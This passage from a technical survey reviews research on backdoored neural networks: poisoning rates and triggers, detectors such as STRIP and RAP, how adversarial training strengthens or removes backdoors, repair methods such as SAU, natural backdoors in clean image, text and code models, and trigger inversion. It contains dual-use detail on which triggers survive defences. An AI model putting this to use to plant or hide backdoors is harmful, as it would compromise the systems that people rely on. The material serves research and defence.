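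Liu and colleagues attribute TeCo's effectiveness to the double aim of backdoor training. The model learns to rely on a simple, repetitive trigger, which some corruptions damage and others leave intact. Clean images contain a richer mix of texture and structure, so different corruptions should affect them at similar severities.

One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. When they applied thresholds from backdoored models to a clean traffic-sign model, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images, compared with an average of 9% for backdoored models of another architecture on the same dataset. If different corruptions affected clean images evenly because of the images' richness, they should do so in a clean model too. Implanting a backdoor may therefore make the effects of different corruptions on clean images more alike. This evidence comes from one dataset and doesn't show which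 model is more accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest using the false-alarm rate to check whether a model has a backdoor.

### Why triggered inputs can be more stable

Triggered inputs often withstand changes that would alter the prediction for a clean input. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, offer an explanation based on text classifiers, where the trigger is a word or sentence. Let t* be the trigger, y_T the target label and x + t* a text with the trigger inserted. An attacker who wants the trigger to work on every text must make even the worst case succeed:

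minimise E[ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · max over x of L( f(x + t*), y_T )

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss over small changes to a training example. Yang and colleagues propose treating the trigger as the example and the rest of the text as the perturbation, which can be as large as a whole review of the opposite class. On this view, poisoning is adversarial training on a single data point, the trigger, and makes the model extremely robust to changes in the text around it.

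In one test, the trigger "cf" was inserted into meaningless texts of 200 random words. A backdoored classifier trained on Amazon reviews labelled 99.56% of them "positive", the attacker's target, compared with 99.99% of real reviews containing the trigger. But the classifier has only two labels, so it might label many random texts "positive" even without the trigger. Testing the same texts without "cf" would show how much difference the trigger made.

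Their defence uses the difference in robustness. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its internal representation until adding it to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected label by at least a set amount, such as 0.1. If adding the word to a new text hardly changes the probability, the text probably contains a trigger. The check takes two predictions per input.

The argument predicts stability when everything except the trigger changes. Adding a word to a text leaves a trigger word such as "cf" intact, but blurring or compressing an image alters its trigger too. Zhu and colleagues measured a trigger's tolerance as the smallest change within its area that alters the prediction. They found that backdoors often tolerated more noise than the model's ordinary task did, which they attribute to the simplicity of most triggers. Across ten attacks, the backdoors with the most tolerant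 triggers were also the easiest to find by trigger reconstruction.

The invented two-neuron model from the previous section shows how a backdoor can tolerate corruption and then fail suddenly. A clean frog had a frog score of 2 and an airplane score of 1.5, so removing just over a quarter of the frog score changes the label. With the trigger, the airplane score was 15. If the frog score stays at 2, corruption must remove almost 87% of the airplane score before the model labels the image a frog again. The backdoor appears unaffected by moderate corruption and then fails over a narrow range, much as the BadNets trigger did between severities 2 and 3 of the contrast test.

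A target-class score far above those of the other classes would also explain why PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered image, a finding cited by Karayalçin and colleagues.

But triggered images are more stable than clean ones only for some attacks and networks. STRIP, an older detector, blends other pictures over the input and flags it if the predictions stay unusually stable. An AUC above 0.5 means triggered images are more stable than clean ones. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests on a pre-activation ResNet-18, STRIP's AUC was 0.79 for BadNets, 0.73 for Blend and 0.97 for LF. It was 0.40 for WaNet, 0.36 for SSBA and 0.28 for Input-Aware, so clean images were more stable under those attacks. Blending in another picture probably disrupts a faint pattern or warp more than a solid patch. The network also matters, since the AUC for Input-Aware was 0.94 on a large vision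 transformer trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

Even for a single trigger, the amount of noise can determine whether a network responds more stably to triggered images or to clean ones. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measured how much random noise in an image changes the outputs of a network's neurons. They used a VGG11 with a BadNets backdoor, whose trigger was a white square of 5 by 5 pixels that worked on 98.09% of images. Noise of up to 8 steps out of 255 changed the neurons' outputs slightly less on triggered images than on clean ones. Noise strong enough to make the images unrecognisable changed the outputs much more on triggered images. Pu and colleagues explain that such strong noise destroys the trigger, which is the main reason for the prediction. They expect faint triggers such as Blend to be fragile under weaker noise too.

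They therefore use very strong noise for detection and sort images into two groups by how much the neurons change. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this method had F1 scores of at least 0.998 for BadNets, Blend, SIG and a trigger that imitates reflections. F1 accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. STRIP scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on each of these triggers except BadNets. The tests did not include WaNet, SSBA or Input-Aware, on which STRIP had done worse than chance.

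## What adversarial training does to backdoors

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resist small perturbations. Instead of the original image, the model trains on the worst version of it that an attack can find within the limit ε:

minimise over θ: Σ max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In each training step, PGD searches for the change δ that raises the loss most on each image. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed images. This slows training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

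Adversarial training uses the labels in the training set, so its effect on a backdoor depends on where the data came from. Images collected from the web to train a model from scratch may include poisoned ones, and adversarial training then also teaches the model to keep predicting the attacker's labels under perturbation. Someone repairing an already trained model can instead use a small set of images whose labels they trust.

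### The claimed trade-off

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) report in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training on poisoned data makes backdoors work better. They poisoned 5% of the training images by putting a small sticker in the corner of some target-class images, and left every label correct. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 2,500 images, or half of the target class.

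| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the trigger's success rate more when fewer images were poisoned. With 1% of the images poisoned, the rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where the rate at 1% poisoning rose from 0.6% to 20.8%. Even with a one-pixel trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues reported changes in the same direction when they used FGSM instead of PGD, a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, or networks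 with twice as many filters.

Their explanation is that an adversarially trained model relies less on fine detail, which small perturbations can change, and more on large, visible features. A trigger is one of those features, and it always appears with the target label. As evidence, they show which pixels most affected the predictions for one clean and one poisoned picture. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, considered this evidence too weak because it rested on a single example. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested more narrowly that robust models use different features, so they pick up triggers more readily when the triggers agree with the image's class.

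The narrower account fits the experiments better. Every poisoned image had its correct label, so an ordinary model could ignore the sticker and recognise the object. The perturbations used in adversarial training make the object harder to recognise but can barely alter an opaque sticker. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack deliberately creates the same situation by adding adversarial perturbations to the poisoned images, so that the model has to rely on the trigger.

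This would also explain why adversarial training strengthened a trigger that people hardly notice, which seems to contradict the idea of visible features. The trigger removed the blue from a small region, and adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Removing the blue can change a colour value by up to 255 steps, but PGD could reverse at most 8 of them.

Backdoor success also changed when robustness did not, so "trade-off" is too strong a word for these results. Under ordinary training, adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network raised the trigger's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

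Weng and colleagues also found that two methods for filtering poison out of training data stopped working. With the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, only 50.1% of the images that one filter removed were poisoned, about the same as if it had picked target-class images at random, since half of those were poisoned. With an ordinary network, the figure was 81.6%. However, the ordinary network's poisoned images had wrong labels and the adversarially trained network's had correct ones, so the training method may not be the only reason for the difference.

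### Perturbations that damage the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that adversarial training can prevent a backdoor if its perturbations damage the trigger. They trained against the usual changes to pixel values as well as spatial perturbations, which distort the picture by shifting pixels slightly. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The random perturbations are a control, set to a strength that reduces clean accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones do.

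| Trigger | Perturbations during training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| BadNets | Spatial, adversarial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| BadNets | Spatial, random | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blend | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blend | Pixel values, adversarial (ε = 4/255) | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blend | Pixel values, random | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Neither pixel nor spatial adversarial training stopped both the BadNets and Blend triggers. Training against pixel changes of up to 12/255 left a BadNets patch with 100% success, and spatial training reduced Blend's success only to about 80%. Gao and colleagues suggest that bending the image easily distorts a small patch. Blend's trigger, a faint cartoon spread over the whole image, presumably remains recognisable when it bends a little, but small changes to pixel values can weaken it. WaNet's warp trigger failed under every kind of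 adversarial training they tried.

Gao and colleagues confirm that pixel-value adversarial training makes patch backdoors stronger up to ε = 12/255. But at 16/255, the patch's success rate fell to nearly zero, and clean accuracy fell to about 70%. They conclude that Weng and colleagues overlooked the size of the perturbation. However, the supplement to Weng and colleagues' paper includes a CIFAR-10 model trained at 16/255, and the trigger worked on 100% of images. The amount of poison may explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training images and Weng and colleagues poisoned 5%. It is unclear why training at 16/255 should defeat a black-and-white patch at all, since a perturbation that small can change a white pixel by only about 6%.

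A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine both kinds of perturbation. This composite training reduced average ASR from 97.2% to 2.4% across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, ASR fell from 97.9% to 5.5% and accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2%. In a 2023 journal version of the paper, composite training no longer fully removed BadNets backdoors when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data.

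Gao and colleagues also tried to optimise the poison against adversarial training. Their attack succeeded at most 2.8% of the time, but it reached only 48.7% even against ordinary training, so a stronger attack might do better.

### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied when poisoned data can implant a backdoor at all. Their theory covers problems with two classes and an attacker who adds a trigger to inputs from one class and labels them as the other. Whether this works depends on a quantity they call memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, such that for *every* way of assigning a label to each set, the learner has some model available that

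- gives each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the correct classifier on real data with probability 1.

Memorisation capacity counts how many groups of irrelevant inputs a model could label arbitrarily without making mistakes on real ones. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a model can switch its label up to ten times across that range, but the correct classifier needs only four switches. Giving one isolated point the opposite label takes two switches, so the six spare switches allow at least three such points. For linear classifiers on d pixel values, the capacity is at least d − s if real images span only s dimensions.

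Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if the capacity, counting only sets of triggered inputs that the attacker could produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. With a capacity of k, an attacker can implant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how flexible the model class is and how reliable the backdoor must be, but not on the amount of clean data. The poisoned share of a large dataset can therefore be tiny. Chen and colleagues, for example, used about 50 poisoned images out of 600,000.

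Ordinary training leaves this spare capacity available to the attacker. Adversarial training uses some of it, because the model must also give the correct label to every perturbed version of a clean image. If the trigger is one of the permitted perturbations, training also constrains the model's output on the inputs the attacker needs.

### High training loss as a sign of poison

The same conflict can reveal that the training data are poisoned. Suppose the trigger is within the limit ε. To be robust on a clean picture of a frog, a model must still answer "frog" when the trigger is added. But the poisoned data contain similar pictures of frogs with the trigger, labelled "airplane". A model can fit both only by memorising individual pictures, which is impossible when there is enough data relative to the model's flexibility. Its loss on perturbed training images therefore stays high.

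Manoj and Blum give a guarantee for a learner that knows which triggers are possible, has enough data and can minimise the robust loss, which is the share of training images that at least one of those triggers would make the model misclassify. Such a learner will either obtain a model that resists the backdoor or find that the loss is too high and reject the data.

They tested the idea on MNIST with a faint X in the top left corner. The X changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they used the same limit for adversarial training. The table shows their results with "0" as the target digit.

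| Poisoned share of training data | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Error on perturbed training images, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |

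With adversarial training, the training error rose by almost the same amount as the share of poisoned data, because the model learned almost none of the wrong labels. With 5% of the data poisoned, its error on clean test images was only 3%. Results were similar for the other nine target digits. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives the same figures, so it isn't separate evidence.

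This warning sign is harder to use on other datasets. A rise from 9% to 13% is noticeable only if the learner knows that clean data would give about 9%. Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model misclassified half of the perturbed test images, so a rise of a few points could easily go unnoticed. They used poison with correct labels, which might not raise the error at all.

### Two opposite results on MNIST

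Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of MNIST and found that adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 0.3 raised the backdoor's success rate from 17% to 67%. Manoj and Blum used the same poisoning rate and perturbation limit, but found that the success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

The experiments differ in their labels and triggers. Manoj and Blum's poisoned images had wrong labels, which contradict what the model learns from adversarial training about clean images. Their trigger, an X, also stayed within the perturbation limit, so PGD could add it to clean digits or erase it from poisoned ones. A sticker that overwrites pixels can change them by up to 1.0, more than three times the limit, in which case PGD could not add or erase it.

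Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the trigger matters more than the labels. When they trained against pixel-value perturbations, a BadNets patch survived even with wrong labels. But this training can defeat a trigger that exceeds the perturbation limit. Their Blend trigger with a mixing ratio of 0.1 can change a pixel by about 25/255, yet training at ε = 4/255 was enough to defeat it. With a ratio of 0.2, training at 8/255 reduced the backdoor's success but didn't eliminate it.

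### Adversarial fine-tuning as a repair

Mu and colleagues proposed a repair that avoids the problem of poisoned labels by using a small set of correctly labelled images. The defender computes untargeted adversarial examples from these images against the backdoored model, then fine-tunes the model to classify them correctly. A second round of fine-tuning on unperturbed images restores some of the lost accuracy. The method is based on their finding that adversarial examples against a backdoored model tend to be classified as the backdoor's target class and to resemble triggered images. If so, the defender is in effect training the model on triggered images with correct labels, without needing to know the trigger.

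Niu and colleagues extended the method to cases where the defender's images may include some poisoned ones. They repeat the repair several times and average the resulting models. After each round, they compare the outputs a(x) of the original model θ′ and the averaged model η:

C(x) = ⟨a(x; θ′), a(x; η)⟩ / ( |a(x; θ′)| · |a(x; η)| )

For an image of a frog with the trigger, the original model's output favours "airplane" and the repaired model's favours "frog", so C is low. The method removes the images with the lowest C and later uses them to train the model away from the attacker's label. As the backdoor disappears, the fine-tuning becomes ordinary adversarial training and also makes the model more robust to perturbations.

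### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

Wei argues that most adversarial examples are irrelevant to the backdoor, and that training on all of them reduces accuracy for no benefit. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) uses only examples that cause the same misclassification in the original backdoored model and the model being repaired. A perturbed image of a frog is a shared example if both models classify it as "airplane", but not if the model being repaired classifies it as "cat" and the original classifies it as "airplane" or "frog". Any image that triggers the backdoor in both models is therefore a shared example.

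SAU alternates between two steps. With PGD, it searches for perturbations that fool both models and make their outputs similar. It then trains the repaired model on clean images with an extra penalty on each shared example x̃:

−log(1 − p(x̃))

Here p(x̃) is the probability that the repaired model gives the original model's wrong answer. The penalty is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1. The penalty pushes the model away from the attacker's label but not towards the correct one.

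Wei tested the method on a pre-activation ResNet-18 with 10% poisoning, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Except in the last column, each cell shows the values before and after repair.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images classified correctly after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.3%, 89.3% | 95.0%, 1.5% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 93.5%, 91.0% | 99.9%, 6.1% | 64.9% |
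| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 90.7%, 91.6% | 98.3%, 1.3% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 84.5%, 88.6% | 98.3%, 1.7% | 58.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 56.2%, 51.5% | 100%, 0.5% | 51.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 56.0%, 50.3% | 99.7%, 0.1% | 25.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Input-Aware | 57.5%, 54.1% | 98.9%, 0.3% | 42.3% |

The trigger can still cause errors despite the low ASR. On Tiny ImageNet, the Blend trigger almost never produced the attacker's label after the repair, but it still halved the model's accuracy. This is a natural result of a penalty that applies only to the original model's wrong answer. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports the same pattern for SAU under reactivation attacks.

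Wei replaced each step of SAU in turn with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training to see which part makes SAU effective. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR on Tiny ImageNet.

| Perturbations | Training loss | BadNets | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU penalty | 50.6%, 0.3% | 51.5%, 0.02% |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.2%, 0.3% | 38.4%, 1.8% |
| Ordinary | SAU penalty | 53.1%, 28.6% | 53.2%, 69.2% |
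| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.7%, 2.5% | 46.4%, 38.0% |

Plain adversarial fine-tuning (last row) almost removed the BadNets backdoor but left the Blend backdoor working on 38% of images. The search for shared examples made removal reliable, and the penalty mainly protected accuracy.

### Repair when attacks don't lead to the target class

The original argument for adversarial fine-tuning depends on adversarial examples resembling triggered images. In the ResNet-18 models of Abad and colleagues, untargeted attacks did not lead to the target class more often than to other classes, so fine-tuning such a model on its adversarial examples would mostly correct errors unrelated to the trigger. Mu and colleagues also adapted their attack settings to each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

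SAU requires less, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which class untargeted attacks usually lead to. Wei proves that if the trigger lies within the perturbation limit, the backdoor's success rate can't exceed the share of images for which some permitted perturbation produces a shared adversarial example (or, for images on which the trigger originally failed, any adversarial example). But SAU searches with only five PGD steps, so it may miss such perturbations.

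SAU compensates with a perturbation limit of 0.2 (51/255), over six times the 8/255 that Abad and colleagues used. An attack of that size could reproduce a complete Blend trigger with a mixing ratio of 0.2. SAU's success is therefore consistent with the finding that attacks with smaller limits don't favor the target class.

A backdoor can survive SAU when its trigger exceeds the limit. The largest pixel change from WaNet's warp averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU removed the backdoor, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU failed. But exceeding the limit doesn't always protect a backdoor, since SAU also removed BadNets, whose opaque patch can change pixels by much more than 0.2. The perturbations probably helped in removing BadNets, because ordinary fine-tuning left a BadNets backdoor largely intact in tests by Xu and colleagues.

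Abad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that lacked the preference on their feature-guided adversarial images. New perturbations could still move images into the target class about as easily as before, but ordinary adversarial vulnerability could explain this result. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors would be a harder test of adversarial training, because the edited units provide almost no gradient for PGD when it starts from clean images.

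## Backdoors found in models that nobody poisoned

Repairs based on adversarial training treat a backdoor as a planted adversarial weakness. Some researchers instead describe adversarial examples as backdoors that arise without poisoning. If they are right, a pattern that reliably sends images to one class is not evidence of tampering, because ordinary training produces such patterns too.

### Fragile features in clean data

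In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that small perturbations fool classifiers by changing patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. Models learn these patterns during training because using them improves accuracy.

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image, scaled so that the numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

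E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a trained classifier put it in another class, then relabelled it as that class. A dog with an imperceptible change became a "cat", so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new classes were picked at random, and 43.7% when all images of a class got the same new label, such as "cat" for every dog. Guessing would give 10%. The second test is stricter because the visible shapes consistently point to the wrong class. For the network to beat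 guessing there, the perturbations must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

A trigger is a useful feature in this sense, but only on poisoned data. In the CIFAR-10 example used earlier to explain poisoning, 5% of the training images have a patch, and all of those are labelled "airplane". If y is +1 for "airplane" and −1 for everything else, the average label is −0.71, and the usefulness of the feature "has the patch" is

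0.05 × (1 + 0.71) / √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

The patch never appears in clean data, so it predicts nothing there. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov similarly contrast an adversarial attacker, who has to analyse the model to find a feature it treats as predictive, with a backdoor attacker, who adds one during training.

If Ilyas and colleagues had stamped a patch for each new class on their images instead of perturbing them, the network would have learned the patches and done no better than chance on ordinary photographs. A model usually loses accuracy when it stops using natural fragile features, but it can stop using a trigger without losing any. An opaque patch is also a robust feature by these definitions, which fits Weng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can strengthen patch backdoors.

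Not all adversarial examples fit the features account. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations, built by another researcher, that don't transfer between models and can't be used to train a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the ordinary sense, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

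### One pattern for many images

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image, so its perturbations are a poor match for a reusable trigger. The closest counterparts in unpoisoned models are adversarial patches, such as the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, and universal perturbations. However, the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues aimed to cause errors without targeting a particular class.

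In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked how many other kinds of trigger have natural versions. They define a natural backdoor as a single fixed transformation that makes an accurate model assign most images to a target class while people still see the original class. Since nobody can compute what people see, they replace that last condition with a limit on how much the transformation changes the image.

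They used 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide and searched 56 ordinarily trained models from public repositories. These were 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer programs. For triggers that change part of an image, the search optimises a mask m and a pattern p:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. For triggers that alter the whole image in a more complex way, such as a colour filter, the search encodes the image as a set of features, changes them with one trainable layer, and decodes the result. In both cases, it minimises

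L(f(x′), t) + λk · (size of change / β)ᵇ, with b > 1

The first term pushes images towards the target class t, and the second grows steeply as the change approaches the limit β. Tao and colleagues based the limits on the sizes of implanted backdoors, so they counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding implanted one.

The table gives average success rates over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. A universal trigger has to work on images of every class, while a class-specific trigger only has to work on images of one class. The universal figure for each model is the best result from five or six target classes.

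| Limit applies to | Trigger | Universal | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| | Dynamic (patch and position vary by image) | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| | Input-Aware | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| | Composite (half of another picture) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Euclidean length of the change | WaNet | 31.5% | 44.5% |
| | Invisible (SSBA) | 95.5% | 91.2% |
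| Largest change to any pixel | Blend | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| | Reflection | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| | SIG | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Distance between internal features | Instagram filter | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| | DFST (sunrise colours) | 89.8% | 96.6% |

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In the text classifiers, triggers of at most ten words were enough, and adding the single word "tomatoes" changed one model's classification of 90% of film reviews. They conclude that WaNet's warp, unlike the other attacks' triggers, has no natural version because such distortions of lines don't occur in real photographs.

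They trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. In most cases, triggers optimised on three CIFAR-10 networks also worked more than 70% of the time on other networks trained on the same images. We would expect this under the features account, since networks trained on the same data should learn the same fragile patterns. However, the class-specific test used dogs and cats, probably one of the easiest pairs to confuse.

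### Colour as a trigger

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, describe a natural backdoor that is easy to interpret. They searched a normally trained ImageNet model for a change of colour and style that would make it classify fish as birds. The filter they found worked on 96% of the validation photographs of fish, which is 48 pictures if "fish" was a single class, since ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class. People could still recognise the fish, but the colours had moved towards those of the bird photographs. The model had apparently learned those colours as a sign of the bird class.

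Measured by the internal features of a separate network, the natural filter altered the images about as much as, or less than, two implanted Instagram filters. It could change individual pixels by any amount, so a search for universal perturbations with a small ε would miss this backdoor. Training a model against universal perturbations helped only a little. For one fish, it raised the change needed from 19.97 to 22.85, compared with 36.24 after ordinary adversarial training and 61.57 after the training method that *DECK* proposes.

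### Natural backdoors after adversarial training

Tao and colleagues, who searched the 56 models, also examined five ResNet-50 models adversarially trained on ImageNet, each with a different limit on the Euclidean length of perturbations. In the models trained with small limits, they consistently found patches of the permitted size that worked more than 70% of the time. In the model trained with the largest limit, 5.0, the patch they found exceeded the permitted size. That model's accuracy on clean images was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training.

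This is unsurprising for patches, because an opaque patch of 22 by 22 pixels can change an image by a Euclidean length of up to 38 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, far more than any change used to train these models. Colour and style triggers showed no steady trend. They worked 20% of the time at a training limit of 1.0 and 60% at 3.0.

### How the limits decide the count

The number of natural backdoors depends heavily on how often a trigger must work to count as one. The CIFAR-10 results for universal triggers cover 220 combinations of model and trigger type:

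| Success rate required | Combinations that qualify, out of 220 | Without composite triggers, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 185 | 165 |
| 80% | 118 | 98 |
| 90% | 84 | 64 |

Composite triggers qualify at every threshold, but they cover half the picture with half of a picture from another class. A person would probably no longer see only the original object, and Tao and colleagues call the high success rate "not surprising".

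Researchers differ widely in the success rate they require before they call something a natural backdoor. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that change a code model's output for a program. They call natural backdoors "prevalent", but in the 38 scenarios for which they report a success rate, it ranges from about 1% to 74%. Only three of those rates exceed 31.5%, the average from which Tao and colleagues concluded that WaNet has no natural version.

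The limit on trigger size matters just as much. Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that sent 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to one class in an unpoisoned VGG16. They conclude that this natural backdoor is easier to exploit than an implanted one whose patch covers 4.6%. But they optimised the natural patch to be small, while the attacker simply chose the size of the implanted one. A fairer comparison would search both models for the smallest patch that works. An implanted trigger can be as small as one pixel, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed on an ImageNet model. If the limit were one pixel, few natural patches would probably count as backdoors. Harikumar and colleagues found no small patches that worked on their clean traffic-sign models.

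Researchers also have to decide what counts as one trigger. Dynamic and Input-Aware triggers look different on every image, and only the procedure that generates them is fixed. If a fixed procedure counts as one trigger, then so does targeted PGD, because it can make an undefended classifier assign almost any image to a chosen class by changing the image slightly. Every undefended classifier would then have a backdoor for every class, and "backdoor" would mean no more than "adversarial example".

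Measuring a trigger's size in new ways reveals more cases. When Tao and colleagues limited how much a trigger could change an image's frequencies, rather than its pixels, they found triggers in 20 models, with an average success rate of 89.4%. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the US programme that ran the TrojAI benchmark, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues instead look for candidates among the clean models that at least half of the competing detectors misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds.

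### Where the analogy fails

A fixed patch that works on most images can reasonably be compared to a backdoor, because anyone who has the patch can reuse it on new images. The two still differ in who can find the trigger and what it can do.

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger and can keep it secret, although other people may find patterns that work as well. The planted backdoor normally exists only in the poisoned model and its copies. Natural backdoors have no planted trigger to keep secret, and their triggers transfer between models, so anyone who trains a network on the same public images can look for one that also works on other people's models.

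An attacker who plants a backdoor also has more freedom over what the trigger does. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted one that switches a model from counting the faces in a photograph to identifying particular people. The closest adversarial example they cite also made a model perform a different task, but its perturbation covered almost 90% of the image. They also planted backdoors triggered by something already in the input, such as a certain name in a film review, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input.

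Natural and implanted triggers may also work differently inside the model. Chen, Sun and colleagues measured how far each kind shifted the internal representations of CodeBERT, a small code model. With implanted triggers, the shift was small in the first seven layers, then jumped to 6.66 at the eighth and reached 7.82 at the twelfth. With natural triggers, it grew gradually from 0.97 to 2.82. One possible explanation is that implanted backdoors have their own units in the later layers, while natural ones rely on ordinary processing. But the natural triggers also worked less often, which could by itself explain their smaller shift in the later layers.

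Tao and colleagues report that pruning methods, including ANP, hardly removed natural backdoors, and they argue that the features responsible also serve normal classification. However, for at least one of these methods, they searched for new triggers after the repair, which is a harder test than the usual one with the original trigger. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on natural patches with correct labels worked better, cutting the patches' success rate from 95.0% to 26.9% and accuracy by two percentage points, but composite triggers still worked every time.

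Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that natural backdoors also differ from universal perturbations because they come from chance associations in the training data, not from an attacker's optimisation. Yet they found their triggers by optimisation, including the unlikely name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". Their best evidence comes from deleting parts of triggers. In a code-search model, adding "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" to code moved it up the results of searches about files. When they removed "filename", which is unusually common in code with descriptions about files, the code's average position fell from the top 31% to the top 41%. But strongly associated words worked only slightly better than random ones outside an optimised trigger. The training data therefore seem to cause part of the weakness, and optimisation turns it into a usable trigger.

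Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. If a customer finds a working trigger in a purchased model, other people could exploit it, but the trigger does not prove that the supplier tampered with the model. Examining the finished weights may not show whether the supplier did.

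## Telling implanted backdoors from natural ones in practice

A company that downloads a classifier usually has its weights and some labelled pictures, but not its training data. It can search the model for a pattern that works as a trigger, but ordinary models contain such patterns too, so it also needs a way to judge whether a pattern is suspicious. The usual test is the pattern's size, on the assumption that planted triggers are smaller than natural ones.

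### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, treated each class in turn as a possible target. For class t, they searched for a mask m and a pattern p that send pictures of every other class to t while covering as little of the picture as possible:

minimise L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t ) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of those values, so an opaque square of 3 by 3 pixels has a size of 9. The search adjusts λ, the weight on size, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion.

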